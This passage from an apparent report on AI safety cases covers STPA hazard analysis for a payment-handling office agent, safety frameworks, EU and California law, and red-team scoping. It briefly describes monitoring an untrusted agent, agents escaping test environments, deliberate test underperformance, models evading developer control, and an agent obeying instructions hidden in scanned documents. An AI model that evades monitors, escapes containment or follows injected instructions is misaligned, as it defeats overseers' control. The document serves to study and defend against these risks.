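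The next step is to describe the control structure. The owner of the firm sets the rules for payments. The manager gives the agent jobs and approves or rejects the payments it prepares. The payment software holds approved payments until four o'clock, then sends them to the bank in one batch. In the other direction, the bank sends statements to the owner, and the manager sees an approval screen with the payee, the account number, the amount and the invoice the agent has attached. A reviewer might question this arrangement, because the manager's only information about the invoice comes through the agent whose work the manager is checking.

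For the control action "the manager approves a payment the agent has prepared", the four types give:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not approve a correct payment before its due date | H2 |
| Given | The manager approves a payment to a fraudster's account | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The manager approves a payment to a new account before phoning the supplier to confirm the change | H1 |
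| Wrong duration | The manager's approval stays in force after the details of the payment have changed | H1 |

Most people would think of the first two without any method. The last type is useful even though an approval is a single click, because the analyst has to ask how long the approval lasts before writing "not applicable".

Imagine that the manager approves a correct payment at ten in the morning. At noon an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, with a "corrected" invoice and a new account number. The agent updates the payment record, as it would for any correction. At four o'clock the software sends the batch, and the money goes to the new account. In step 4, the analysts might find several causes:

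- The manager believes that the approval covers the details on the screen, while the software attaches it to the payment's reference number. The manager's process model is wrong.
- The software does not notify the manager when the details change, so feedback is missing.
- At four o'clock the software checks that an approval exists but does not compare the details.
- The owner asked for this arrangement, because approving every small correction again took up too much of the manager's time.

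The safety case relies on a person to catch most of the forged invoices that the agent accepts, but in this scenario the manager has approved a correct payment and never sees the forged details. The trial with planted errors would not have exposed this problem, because every planted error was already on the screen when staff looked at it.

A reviewer could turn this scenario into a request for evidence:

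> Show that no payment can reach the bank with details that differ from those the manager approved. Send us the rule that cancels an approval, and the results of tests that change the payee, account number, amount or date of an approved payment. Make each change just after approval, an hour before the batch and while the batch is going out, through each of the agent's four tools. For each test, report whether the payment went out and what the manager saw. Please also tell us how many payments changed after approval during your pilot.

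Four details, three moments and four tools make 48 combinations, few enough to test them all. A single payment that goes out with altered details refutes the claim. The pilot's figure for how often customers correct approved payments would help the reviewer judge whether the safeguard will remain in place once the system is in use. If customers make such corrections every day, they will probably press the developer to relax the rule.

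### STPA applied to AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an agent inside an AI company. The agent helps staff with research and has access to confidential code. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so the company monitors it with software and human auditors.

Mylius listed six losses the company might suffer and focused on one, the loss of its intellectual property. The 18 hazards came from a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about. Mylius followed one hazard through the analysis, then developed four unsafe control actions in detail, chosen as a cross-section rather than for their importance.

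Two of the four scenarios show what this added. In one, staff discover that the agent is misbehaving but delay shutting it down because the company wants an urgent project finished. Mylius traces the delay to conflicting goals, managers who underestimate the possible damage, and security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In the other, a program sends a command to clear the agent's memory between tasks. A bug stops the command from working, and nothing in the system checks that the memory was cleared. A reviewer who saw only test results for the monitoring software would not learn about either problem.

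It is harder to say how much STPA itself contributed. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so any careful reader might have added to it without STPA. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could reveal these causes, and no second analyst applied another method to the same sketch. The analysis also took its hazards from the threat model, so it provides little evidence of how well STPA would uncover a hazard that the threat model lacked.

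The link to the safety case may be the more useful contribution. Mylius describes a pattern in which the top claim is that the system is safe in a stated setting. The next level has one claim for each loss, that the company has prevented it, and the level below that has claims about hazards. Further levels cover control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, down to the evidence for particular safeguards. If the maker of the office agent added a plug-in, it could look up which control actions the plug-in affects and follow the links to the claims that need new evidence. With a safety case written as ordinary prose, someone would have to reread the whole document.

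Developers did not publish anything like this at the time. Mylius found that their safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. The paper recommends that developers at least name their method, which would let an outsider ask to see its results.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA more generally to the way people build and use AI. They developed their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), through three cases: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards.

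PHASE broadens the list of losses to include, for example, privacy and creativity, and it allows a component to change its role in the control structure. A doctor who may ignore the sepsis warning controls how it is used. If the hospital requires the doctor to follow the warning, the software in effect controls the doctor. Similarly, the office agent in effect controls the manager if the owner tells the manager to approve everything the agent has not flagged.

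Finding unsafe control actions required little change, though Rismani and colleagues found that an action's safety often depends as much on its social setting as on its timing. For instance, a team may leave out a safety requirement because its deadline is too close. In the last step, the researchers added a type of loss scenario that is uncommon in traditional engineering: a change in the system's capabilities. After a model update, the office agent might become able to read handwriting in scanned documents. It could then follow instructions in a scanned letter that it previously couldn't read, even though nobody had changed its tools or permissions.

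Analysts need to draw a system's boundary before they can decide which hazards its operators can control. This was difficult for the image generators, and it is also difficult for general-purpose agents. "Use of the demo" was too vague, because people could use the demo for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues instead analysed making and publishing a particular storyboard, so the boundary included the user's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The maker of the office agent could likewise analyse "paying suppliers", but would struggle to analyse "office work". Hazard analysis can therefore produce many scenarios for a chosen use, but it doesn't help much in choosing that use, and any use that nobody chooses gets no scenarios.

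None of the three cases involved an agent, and the lead author carried out all the analyses, with checks by the co-authors and outside experts. The cases still support the earlier point that testing a model alone is not enough. The sepsis model could be acceptably accurate, but a doctor who misunderstands its alarms could still misdiagnose a baby.

### Do these methods find more?

The most frequently cited success story comes from Google. According to Mylius, two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of Google's services. They found defects, and Google could probably have avoided at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. That would be an excellent result for the effort, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and no comparable pair of engineers spent the same five months on another method. John Thomas, who co-wrote the account, also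 co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Google reports that it began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40 and that STPA has uncovered unknown problems before they caused outages. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, adds that STPA caught design flaws that traditional methods had missed, which saved months of rework. Some of Google's engineers evidently find the method worthwhile. But slides from a later talk, published by the computing association USENIX (2025), overstate its coverage by calling its output a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can suffer a loss. Analysts derive the list from the losses they thought of and the diagram they drew, so it can be no more complete than those inputs.

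Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning. Every group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once each, on a different system each time, and listed the safety requirements that the software should meet. The averages were:

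| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types found | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA does best on the first two rows, but "recall" here doesn't have its usual meaning, the share of all the real requirements that a group found. Nobody knew the real total, so the researchers divided each method's count by the combined count from all three methods. The three averages add up to 1, which suggests that a requirement found by two methods was counted twice in the total, unless the lists never overlapped. With double counting, three methods that produced identical lists would each score 0.33. STPA's 0.44 would then mean that its lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists and nearly twice as long as those from fault trees, not that it found 44% of the real requirements.

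The share of requirement types each method found is more informative about gaps. On average, the STPA groups missed 30% of the types that the three methods found between them, which is a good reason to use more than one method. However, part of the classification came from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call FMEA and fault trees more efficient because they took fewer minutes, but STPA produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA.

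These findings come from three group reports per method, written by people with little experience of safety analysis. They are some evidence that STPA helps beginners produce longer and more varied lists. They do not establish whether the extra entries would have prevented accidents, or whether an experienced engineer would also have thought of them.

Sulaman and colleagues found less support for STPA. They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes, and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. This was a qualitative study of a single product, so it cannot settle whether STPA is better either. A braking system also has a fixed function and fairly few parts, and any advantage of STPA ought to be greater where people and organisations play a larger role, as they would with the office agent. I know of no controlled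 comparison on an AI agent in this work, so the case for using STPA there rests on its reasoning and on examples.

Differences between teams may matter as much as differences between methods. In ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, seven experienced teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia plant. The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. Their methods included HAZOP, diagrams similar to fault trees, and checklists drawn from past accidents (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*).

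Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. They caution in a footnote that this agreement concerns the major accidents the teams went on to calculate, and that extending it to accident prevention in general would be misleading because the methods differ greatly in their ability to reveal hazards.

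The teams agreed much less about probability. Their estimates of how often the connection for loading and unloading ammonia trucks would fail ranged from about once in 500 years to about once in seven million years, a factor of 14,000. They had used different sources of failure data and considered different causes. One team counted how many independent failures an accident would require instead of calculating probabilities, a method that ignores how strong each safeguard is. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most probable scenarios, while the other six teams ranked it the least probable.

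The comparison offers only limited encouragement to a reviewer of the office agent. Chemical engineers had decades of accidents to learn from, and everyone knows that a tank of ammonia can burst. The makers of general-purpose agents have a much shorter record. Independent teams would probably all list forged invoices, but they seem less likely to all think of an approval that remains valid after the payment it was for has been made.

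### Cost, judgement and the diagram

A full hazard analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, giving up to 80 unsafe control actions, and each of those can have four types of loss scenario, giving up to 320 scenarios. The total grows in proportion to the number of control actions, by at most 16 scenarios for each, although they call the growth potentially exponential. For an agent, the more serious difficulty is that the number of control actions can grow quickly as customers connect more tools and more people give instructions.

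Mylius suggests limiting the work by starting with the losses that matter most and analysing only the control actions that could lead to them. Analysts can also reuse much of their work. The maker of the office agent could analyse payment approval once and apply the results to every customer with the same approval software. Both suggestions are sensible, but choosing the most important losses raises the original problem of scope again. If the developer starts with theft from the firm and never gets to harm to the firm's customers, it will miss the case in which the agent sends invoices with the wrong bank details.

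The outcome also depends on the analysts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that people bring their own values and assumptions to each step, and that although PHASE lets analysts include social causes, a careless analyst can still leave them out. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and check their lists against one another. For the office agent, I expect a bookkeeper and a security engineer would produce quite different lists. Two independent lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards both analysts missed, a technique covered later. Listing the losses first also lets a reader see what the analysts left out and object.

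Errors in the diagram are harder to notice. If the control structure lacks an arrow, the analysts will not examine that control action, however carefully they fill in their tables. In STPA terms, the customer who saved the bank password where the code runner could open it gave the agent a new control action, "release a payment", which is not in the developer's diagram. Another firm's agent that sends persuasive emails may also exert a kind of control that the diagram omits.

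Mylius worked from a published description and recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers, partly to check that the diagram is accurate. A reviewer can do a simple version of this check without repeating the analysis. The reviewer can list the logins, tools and permissions in a working installation and find where each one appears in the diagram, then use the records of a few dozen jobs to see who or what prompted each action. Any login without an arrow, or any action prompted by someone outside the diagram, points to scenarios the analysis skipped.

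Rismani and colleagues note that STPA represents all interaction as control and feedback, which leaves little room for people who decide things together or influence one another informally. For example, a manager and a bookkeeper may each approve a doubtful payment because each assumes the other has checked it. An analyst can record this as two mistaken process models, but might not think to look for it.

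### Hazard analysis by language models

Much of STPA consists of going through long lists in a fixed order, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT look for unsafe control actions in an emergency braking system and an electricity management system, and compared its answers with published analyses by human experts. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone, but experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges could do better than experts by themselves. Instructions written specifically for STPA made ChatGPT's answers more relevant but less comprehensive, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find omissions.

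Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that in other early studies, about half or less of the models' output was correct. They thought the models had lacked context, since one of the earlier tools supplied only one control action at a time. Their own system gives the model a diagram of the whole control structure, along with the losses and hazards, and prompts it for up to 50 results at once. Engineers still write the losses and hazards, draw the diagram, and reject results that do not apply.

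Today's models are far more capable than those in the early studies, so the old error rates are a poor guide to current performance. The measure is also flawed. The share of a model's suggestions that an engineer accepts shows how much of the list is sensible but doesn't measure what the list omits, so a model that proposed only ten obvious scenarios, all correct, would get a perfect score.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that deals with part of this problem. For every combination of controller, control action and type, the program creates an empty slot that the language model must fill with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. The model therefore cannot skip the question of how long an approval lasts. In tests with models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

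Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to tools of this kind. They warn that such a tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may also fail to record which model and instructions produced a result. Their software keeps these records and withholds the finished report while known errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding this. When the software analysed its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered all eight rules that the researchers had derived for governing it, while a weaker pair recovered three.

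The empty slots don't guarantee a complete analysis, because the language model writes the list of losses and the control structure freely before the program creates any slots. If the model leaves the payment batch out of the office agent's control structure, the program will still complete every slot for the remaining actions. The check against real logins and job records is therefore just as necessary when software has done the analysis.

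Running several models and comparing their answers may help, but differences in wording can look like disagreement. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two analyses because they used different names for the same controllers. Even the improved version, which compares the words in each entry, found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a method that compares meanings. A reviewer who counts every unmatched entry as a new hazard would greatly overstate how much a second model had added. Agreement can also mislead, since models trained on similar text may overlook the same hazards. If the maker of the office agent uses the same model to run the agent and to analyse its hazards, the analysis may also miss a type of forgery that the agent fails to recognise.

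## How safety frameworks and laws select the risks to be examined

A hazard analysis starts from a chosen set of losses. The largest AI developers have already made much of that choice in their frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which severe risks a developer tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches set levels of ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the evaluation group METR counted twelve by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Buhl and colleagues followed these frameworks when they sketched a safety case for a current frontier system, so their sketch covers only catastrophic risks from certain dangerous capabilities.

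### From a risk domain to a test

A developer first picks a few risk domains, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the twelve companies track two to four. Within each domain, the developer writes threat models. In one of Meta's, an AI carries out an entire attack on a company's fully patched network with no human help, perhaps to demand a ransom.

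Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. To test a model against a threshold, developers use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for tasks too dangerous to test directly, such as attacking a real power station.

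A safety framework mostly reduces the number of scenarios at each step, whereas STPA increases it. A domain missing from the framework's list gets no threat models, and therefore no thresholds or tests.

### A cyber claim, followed down the template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed public account of this narrowing. The template applies an inability argument to cyberattacks, and the argument must hold even with every safeguard removed. At most steps, the main claim is accompanied by a side-claim that the step has left out nothing important.

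In one worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The target could be a water company.

The full safety case would first divide all risk into domains: cyber, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and perhaps others. The side-claim is that the list includes every major domain and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues leave this claim outside their template and suggest that developers support it with outside assessments or a method such as STPA. The office agent that pays a forged invoice is excluded at this step, before anyone has asked how often this happens or how much it costs. The case involves neither a weapon nor a loss of control, because a fraudster deceived the agent, and the fraudster did not need its help to hack anything.

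The template next separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Every attack falls into one of these groups, but only the conventional branch leads to tests, so the safety case would contain no test results that bear on a newly invented attack on the water company. For novel attacks, the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters, or specific reasons the claim might be false. The first is that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, especially if people have downloaded the model and the developer cannot recall it. The second is that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

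Each conventional risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Five kinds of attacker, six methods and four kinds of target would give 120 combinations. Because there are so many, the template requires tests of at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated skills. The reasoning is that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

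That saves a lot of work, but it assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for models as for people. A model might fail at a beginner's step, such as finding its way around a clumsy control panel, yet spot a flaw in source code that specialists had missed for years. The rule also measures danger by skill, so it would miss the added danger from a model that lets a competent criminal attack thirty water companies a month instead of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a way to include the number of attacks as well as their sophistication. They add that some methods of attack may be secret for national security reasons, in which case the developer cannot list them without a government's help.

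The template then replaces "finding and exploiting weaknesses" with two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver searches a test system for a hidden string of characters. These exercises are easy to mark because the marker only has to check whether the solver found the string. But a real attack on the water company might begin with a phone call to trick an engineer, and an exercise built around flawed software would probably omit that.

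Total scores can also hide strong performance on one kind of task. For example, an unaided novice might solve 3 of 40 exercises and a cybersecurity apprentice 15. If a novice with the model solves 11, fewer than the apprentice, the model passes. But if those 11 include all six exercises on industrial control software, the result should do little to reassure the water company. Goemans and colleagues warn about aggregate scores in general terms and note that evaluators under commercial pressure may prefer tasks that the model performs badly on.

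Someone also has to decide how to run the test. A novice typing into a chat window may get less out of a model than the same novice using an agent that a more skilled person has built around it, so testing only the chat window would miss what the novice could do with the agent. Evaluators may also fail to draw out everything the model can do because they write poor prompts or leave out useful tools. A state attacker may have a private collection of software flaws to use for training the model further.

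When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI scored the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that this scoring rule, which looks like a technical detail, is a decision about which error to prefer. If OpenAI had scored refusals as failures, a capable model that refused could have been judged incapable.

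A reviewer of a safety case in this form would do well to read the side-claims first. The template leaves three of them as assumptions with no supporting evidence: that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition; that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks; and that it has identified all the key reasons a test might understate the model's ability. The template does call for support for the choice of risk models, such as outside validation. Even so, Goemans and colleagues end by asking whether anyone can know that all the relevant risk models are on the list, and describe that uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

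Inability arguments for cyber risk are now much harder to make than in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its framework. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported the same month that it was less confident in one of its risk assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

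Once a model can do the proxy tasks, those tests become less informative, and the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. The safety case must then cover scenarios that an inability argument could ignore, such as a stolen account, a successful jailbreak, or a trusted customer who misuses special access.

### What three developers track

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use thresholds, but they list different risks and choose them for different reasons. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and METR's description of version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

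| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Reason for including a risk | Among the most severe potential harms, such as a threat to human existence; detailed criteria go in separate reports | Meets all five criteria | Lies on a main foreseeable path to severe harm |
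| No threshold for | Cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons; manipulation | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological; several kinds of autonomy | Paths nobody foresaw; harm below the "severe" level |

OpenAI's test is the most explicit. A capability counts only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). The office agent's forged invoices would fail on severity, and arguably on novelty, since people paid forged invoices long before AI.

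The second criterion, "measurable", depends on how good the available tests are, whereas the other four, such as plausibility and severity, describe the danger itself. A risk is no smaller because nobody has worked out how to test for it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this problem by listing five "Research Categories" for which OpenAI is developing threat models and tests: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI now handles persuasion separately, through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

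In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. The new framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber and weapons risks, including some that OpenAI left out of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI still describes the older document as the foundation of its approach, but a reviewer who reads only that document would get an incomplete list of risks.

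Anthropic's list, by contrast, has narrowed. An earlier version, 2.2, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and committed the company to investigate cyber operations. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons and has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd to keep cyber out of the core threat models, but acknowledges an argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic's position is harder to follow because its policy proposal for governments includes offensive cyber operations among the risks to prioritise. The company still tests cyber abilities and deals with some other harms through its usage policy, but no result on a cyber test triggers anything under its safety framework.

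The same document has a smaller omission in its testing for automated research. The threshold mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now Anthropic will test only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. This is a sensible place to start, but a model that could do the work of a large weapons laboratory, though not of an AI company, could cross the threshold without any of the planned tests detecting it.

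Anthropic has also changed where it explains its choices. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that gives its criteria for choosing threat models, and the February 2026 report does so in an appendix. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a separate claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", which gives reviewers something more definite to challenge than an unstated assumption. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

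Google DeepMind's list is the broadest of the three and the only one with a threshold for manipulation. But its criterion for including a risk is the loosest, because two careful teams could interpret "main" and "foreseeable" differently and produce different lists.

### Grading the reasons for leaving a risk out

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how well companies explain such choices. They scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and a second scored the fourth, then two others checked all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median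 of 18%.

One criterion concerns exclusions. A company can satisfy it by covering all the main risks in the research literature, or by giving a strong reason for each one it leaves out. The reason has to refer to published research, the company's own threat modelling, or named outside experts. The scores were:

| Score for justifying exclusions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
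| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

OpenAI did best because it publishes its criteria and names risks it may track later, but it does not explain which criterion each excluded risk fails. Cohere says it rejects nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because studies of them lack mature methods and clear threat models. This reason resembles OpenAI's "measurable" criterion and faces the same objection, that immature research on a danger is poor evidence that the danger is small.

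Google DeepMind's score of 10% is puzzling. Stelling and colleagues describe it as the only company to cover all four of the domains they suggest, and they credit it with breaking down loss of control further. It should have scored higher under the criterion as worded.

Companies scored even lower on finding unknown risks before release. Amazon scored 10%, G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, and the other nine scored 0%. A few companies did better on looking for new risks after release, with Meta and Cohere each scoring 50%. This later search guards against dangers that build up slowly, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to decide before launch.

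The study graded documents, so it gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red teaming, which the company described in 2022 but did not include in its framework. A company could also score well by describing a process that works badly. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall, and the study graded an old version of Anthropic's policy, 2.2. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how careful the companies are in private, but much better evidence that an outsider usually cannot learn from a framework why a particular risk is missing.

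### The legal minimum

Until recently, a developer could leave any risk domain out of its safety framework. Two laws now require the largest developers to cover a minimum set of domains, in rather different ways.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

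- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The company must also list other risks, such as risks to public health, public security or fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic, using what it knows about its own model and similar ones. For each systemic risk it identifies, it must then write a suitable number of risk scenarios in suitable detail.

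This is closer to a hazard analysis than anything in the three companies' frameworks, and a reviewer can compare the written scenarios with the tests. The weakness is that the company decides so much for itself. Martino Lena argues that the Code names the stages at which a company must disclose something, but lets the company define what is relevant. The Code also requires measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, according to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A risk that arises mainly from how customers use a model would fit those tiers badly, even if the company had listed it.

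Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then see which company's choices were unusual, though this would not make anyone choose better.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has no general duty to search for risks. It has a definition instead. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

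- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they deal with these risks. It must cover their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, and risks from models they use internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Developers that violate their own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

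*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which governments trust companies to design their own risk management but check what they claim. It reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Both laws are far removed from everyday failures like those of the office agent. If each misdirected payment were worth $5,000, it would take more than 200,000 of them in a single incident to pass California's financial limit. Even then, the agent would not have committed theft, because it would have been deceived. The European definition of systemic risk comes a little closer, since it can include harm that spreads at scale as other businesses build on a model. A flaw shared by fifty thousand installations might therefore qualify. But these duties fall on the model's developer, so a company that builds the office agent on a licensed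 model will usually have no duty under either set of rules to write a scenario about invoices.

### Does EU law reach tests before release?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. This exemption has mattered more since 2026, when AI agents got out of their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic and other developers disclosed these incidents, which raise the question of whether the European Commission can regulate how a company contains and tests a model before releasing it.

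The plain wording suggests that it cannot. The exemption is also reasonable, because a university or a start-up should not need to satisfy a regulator before trying something in the laboratory.

The weaker argument for the other side is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that has broken into a real company's server has met those conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The stronger argument is based on the duties on systemic risk. A company that signs the Code has to complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model, and the assessment would mean little if the Commission could not ask about the tests behind it.

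Once a model is on the European market, the Commission has a good case for demanding the results of earlier tests, because they support the risk assessment. It has a weaker case for regulating how the company ran those tests, including what happens if the agent escapes. If the company never releases the model, the Commission may not be able to demand the results either. For example, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had no current plans to release the model it calls Model 2. California's law avoids part of this problem by requiring the published framework to cover internal use.

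A safety case for release covers only the period from release onward, and the exemption may remove the legal reason to cover anything earlier. Harm that the agent causes during testing could therefore be left out of every list of scenarios.

### Are short lists a good idea?

The best argument for a short list is that some harms have to be prevented the first time. The maker of the office agent can learn from the first hundred misdirected payments, but nobody can learn from an engineered pandemic in the same way. Specialists who can judge a biological threat model are also scarce, and a framework that gave every possible harm equal attention would waste their time. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, saying it prefers to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

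Short lists also make it possible to compare companies. METR could compare the domains of twelve companies, and Stelling and colleagues could calculate that a company matching its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post defending Anthropic's revised policy, describes an earlier, related hope that such policies would tie capability tests to threat models and build common knowledge about risks.

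A threshold written in advance can also change what a company does. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a level of cyber ability that its framework had already described. Without that description, there might have been a long argument about whether the same test results mattered.

The drawback of a list is that people tend to examine only what is on it. All three developers' lists consist mainly of dangers that someone foresaw and could turn into a test of ability. But ability accounts for only part of what goes wrong with an agent. No capability threshold would reveal the delayed shutdown in Mylius's analysis, for example, because that failure lies in the company's priorities and in who has the authority to overrule them.

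Ordinary failures can also add up to large losses. If 50,000 firms use the office agent and each loses $2,000 a year to its mistakes, the total is $100 million a year. No single incident comes near a catastrophe, and the model would remain under every threshold in the three frameworks.

A defender of short lists can reply that the model's developer should deal with pandemics and the company that sells the agent should deal with invoices. That division is probably right, provided that the company selling the agent knows what it is responsible for. At present, it may see that the model passed its developer's safety tests and assume that these covered more than they did. A reviewer could ask the developer which risks it excluded and why, and then ask the company selling the agent which of them it has taken on.

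## How red teams decide where to look

A red team starts with the system and tries to make it fail, so it may find a scenario missing from the lists of dangers that safety frameworks and laws start from. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. Few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Testers have limited time, and what they find depends heavily on where they are told to look.

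### What a scoping document settles

A scoping document records what the developer and the red team have agreed to test. Suppose the maker of the office agent hires four security engineers for two weeks. Their document might look like this (the details are invented):

| The document fixes | Choice for the office agent | A scenario this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The release candidate of 1 March | An update in April lets the agent read handwriting |
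| Tools and permissions | Email, browser and payment preparation; code runner off | The code runner opens a folder that contains the bank password |
| Safeguards | All on | Someone gets past the input filter |
| Harms in scope | Theft of money or client data | The agent writes harsher reminders to customers whose English is poor |
| Testers' expertise | Security engineering | The agent charges the wrong rate of sales tax, which only a bookkeeper would notice |
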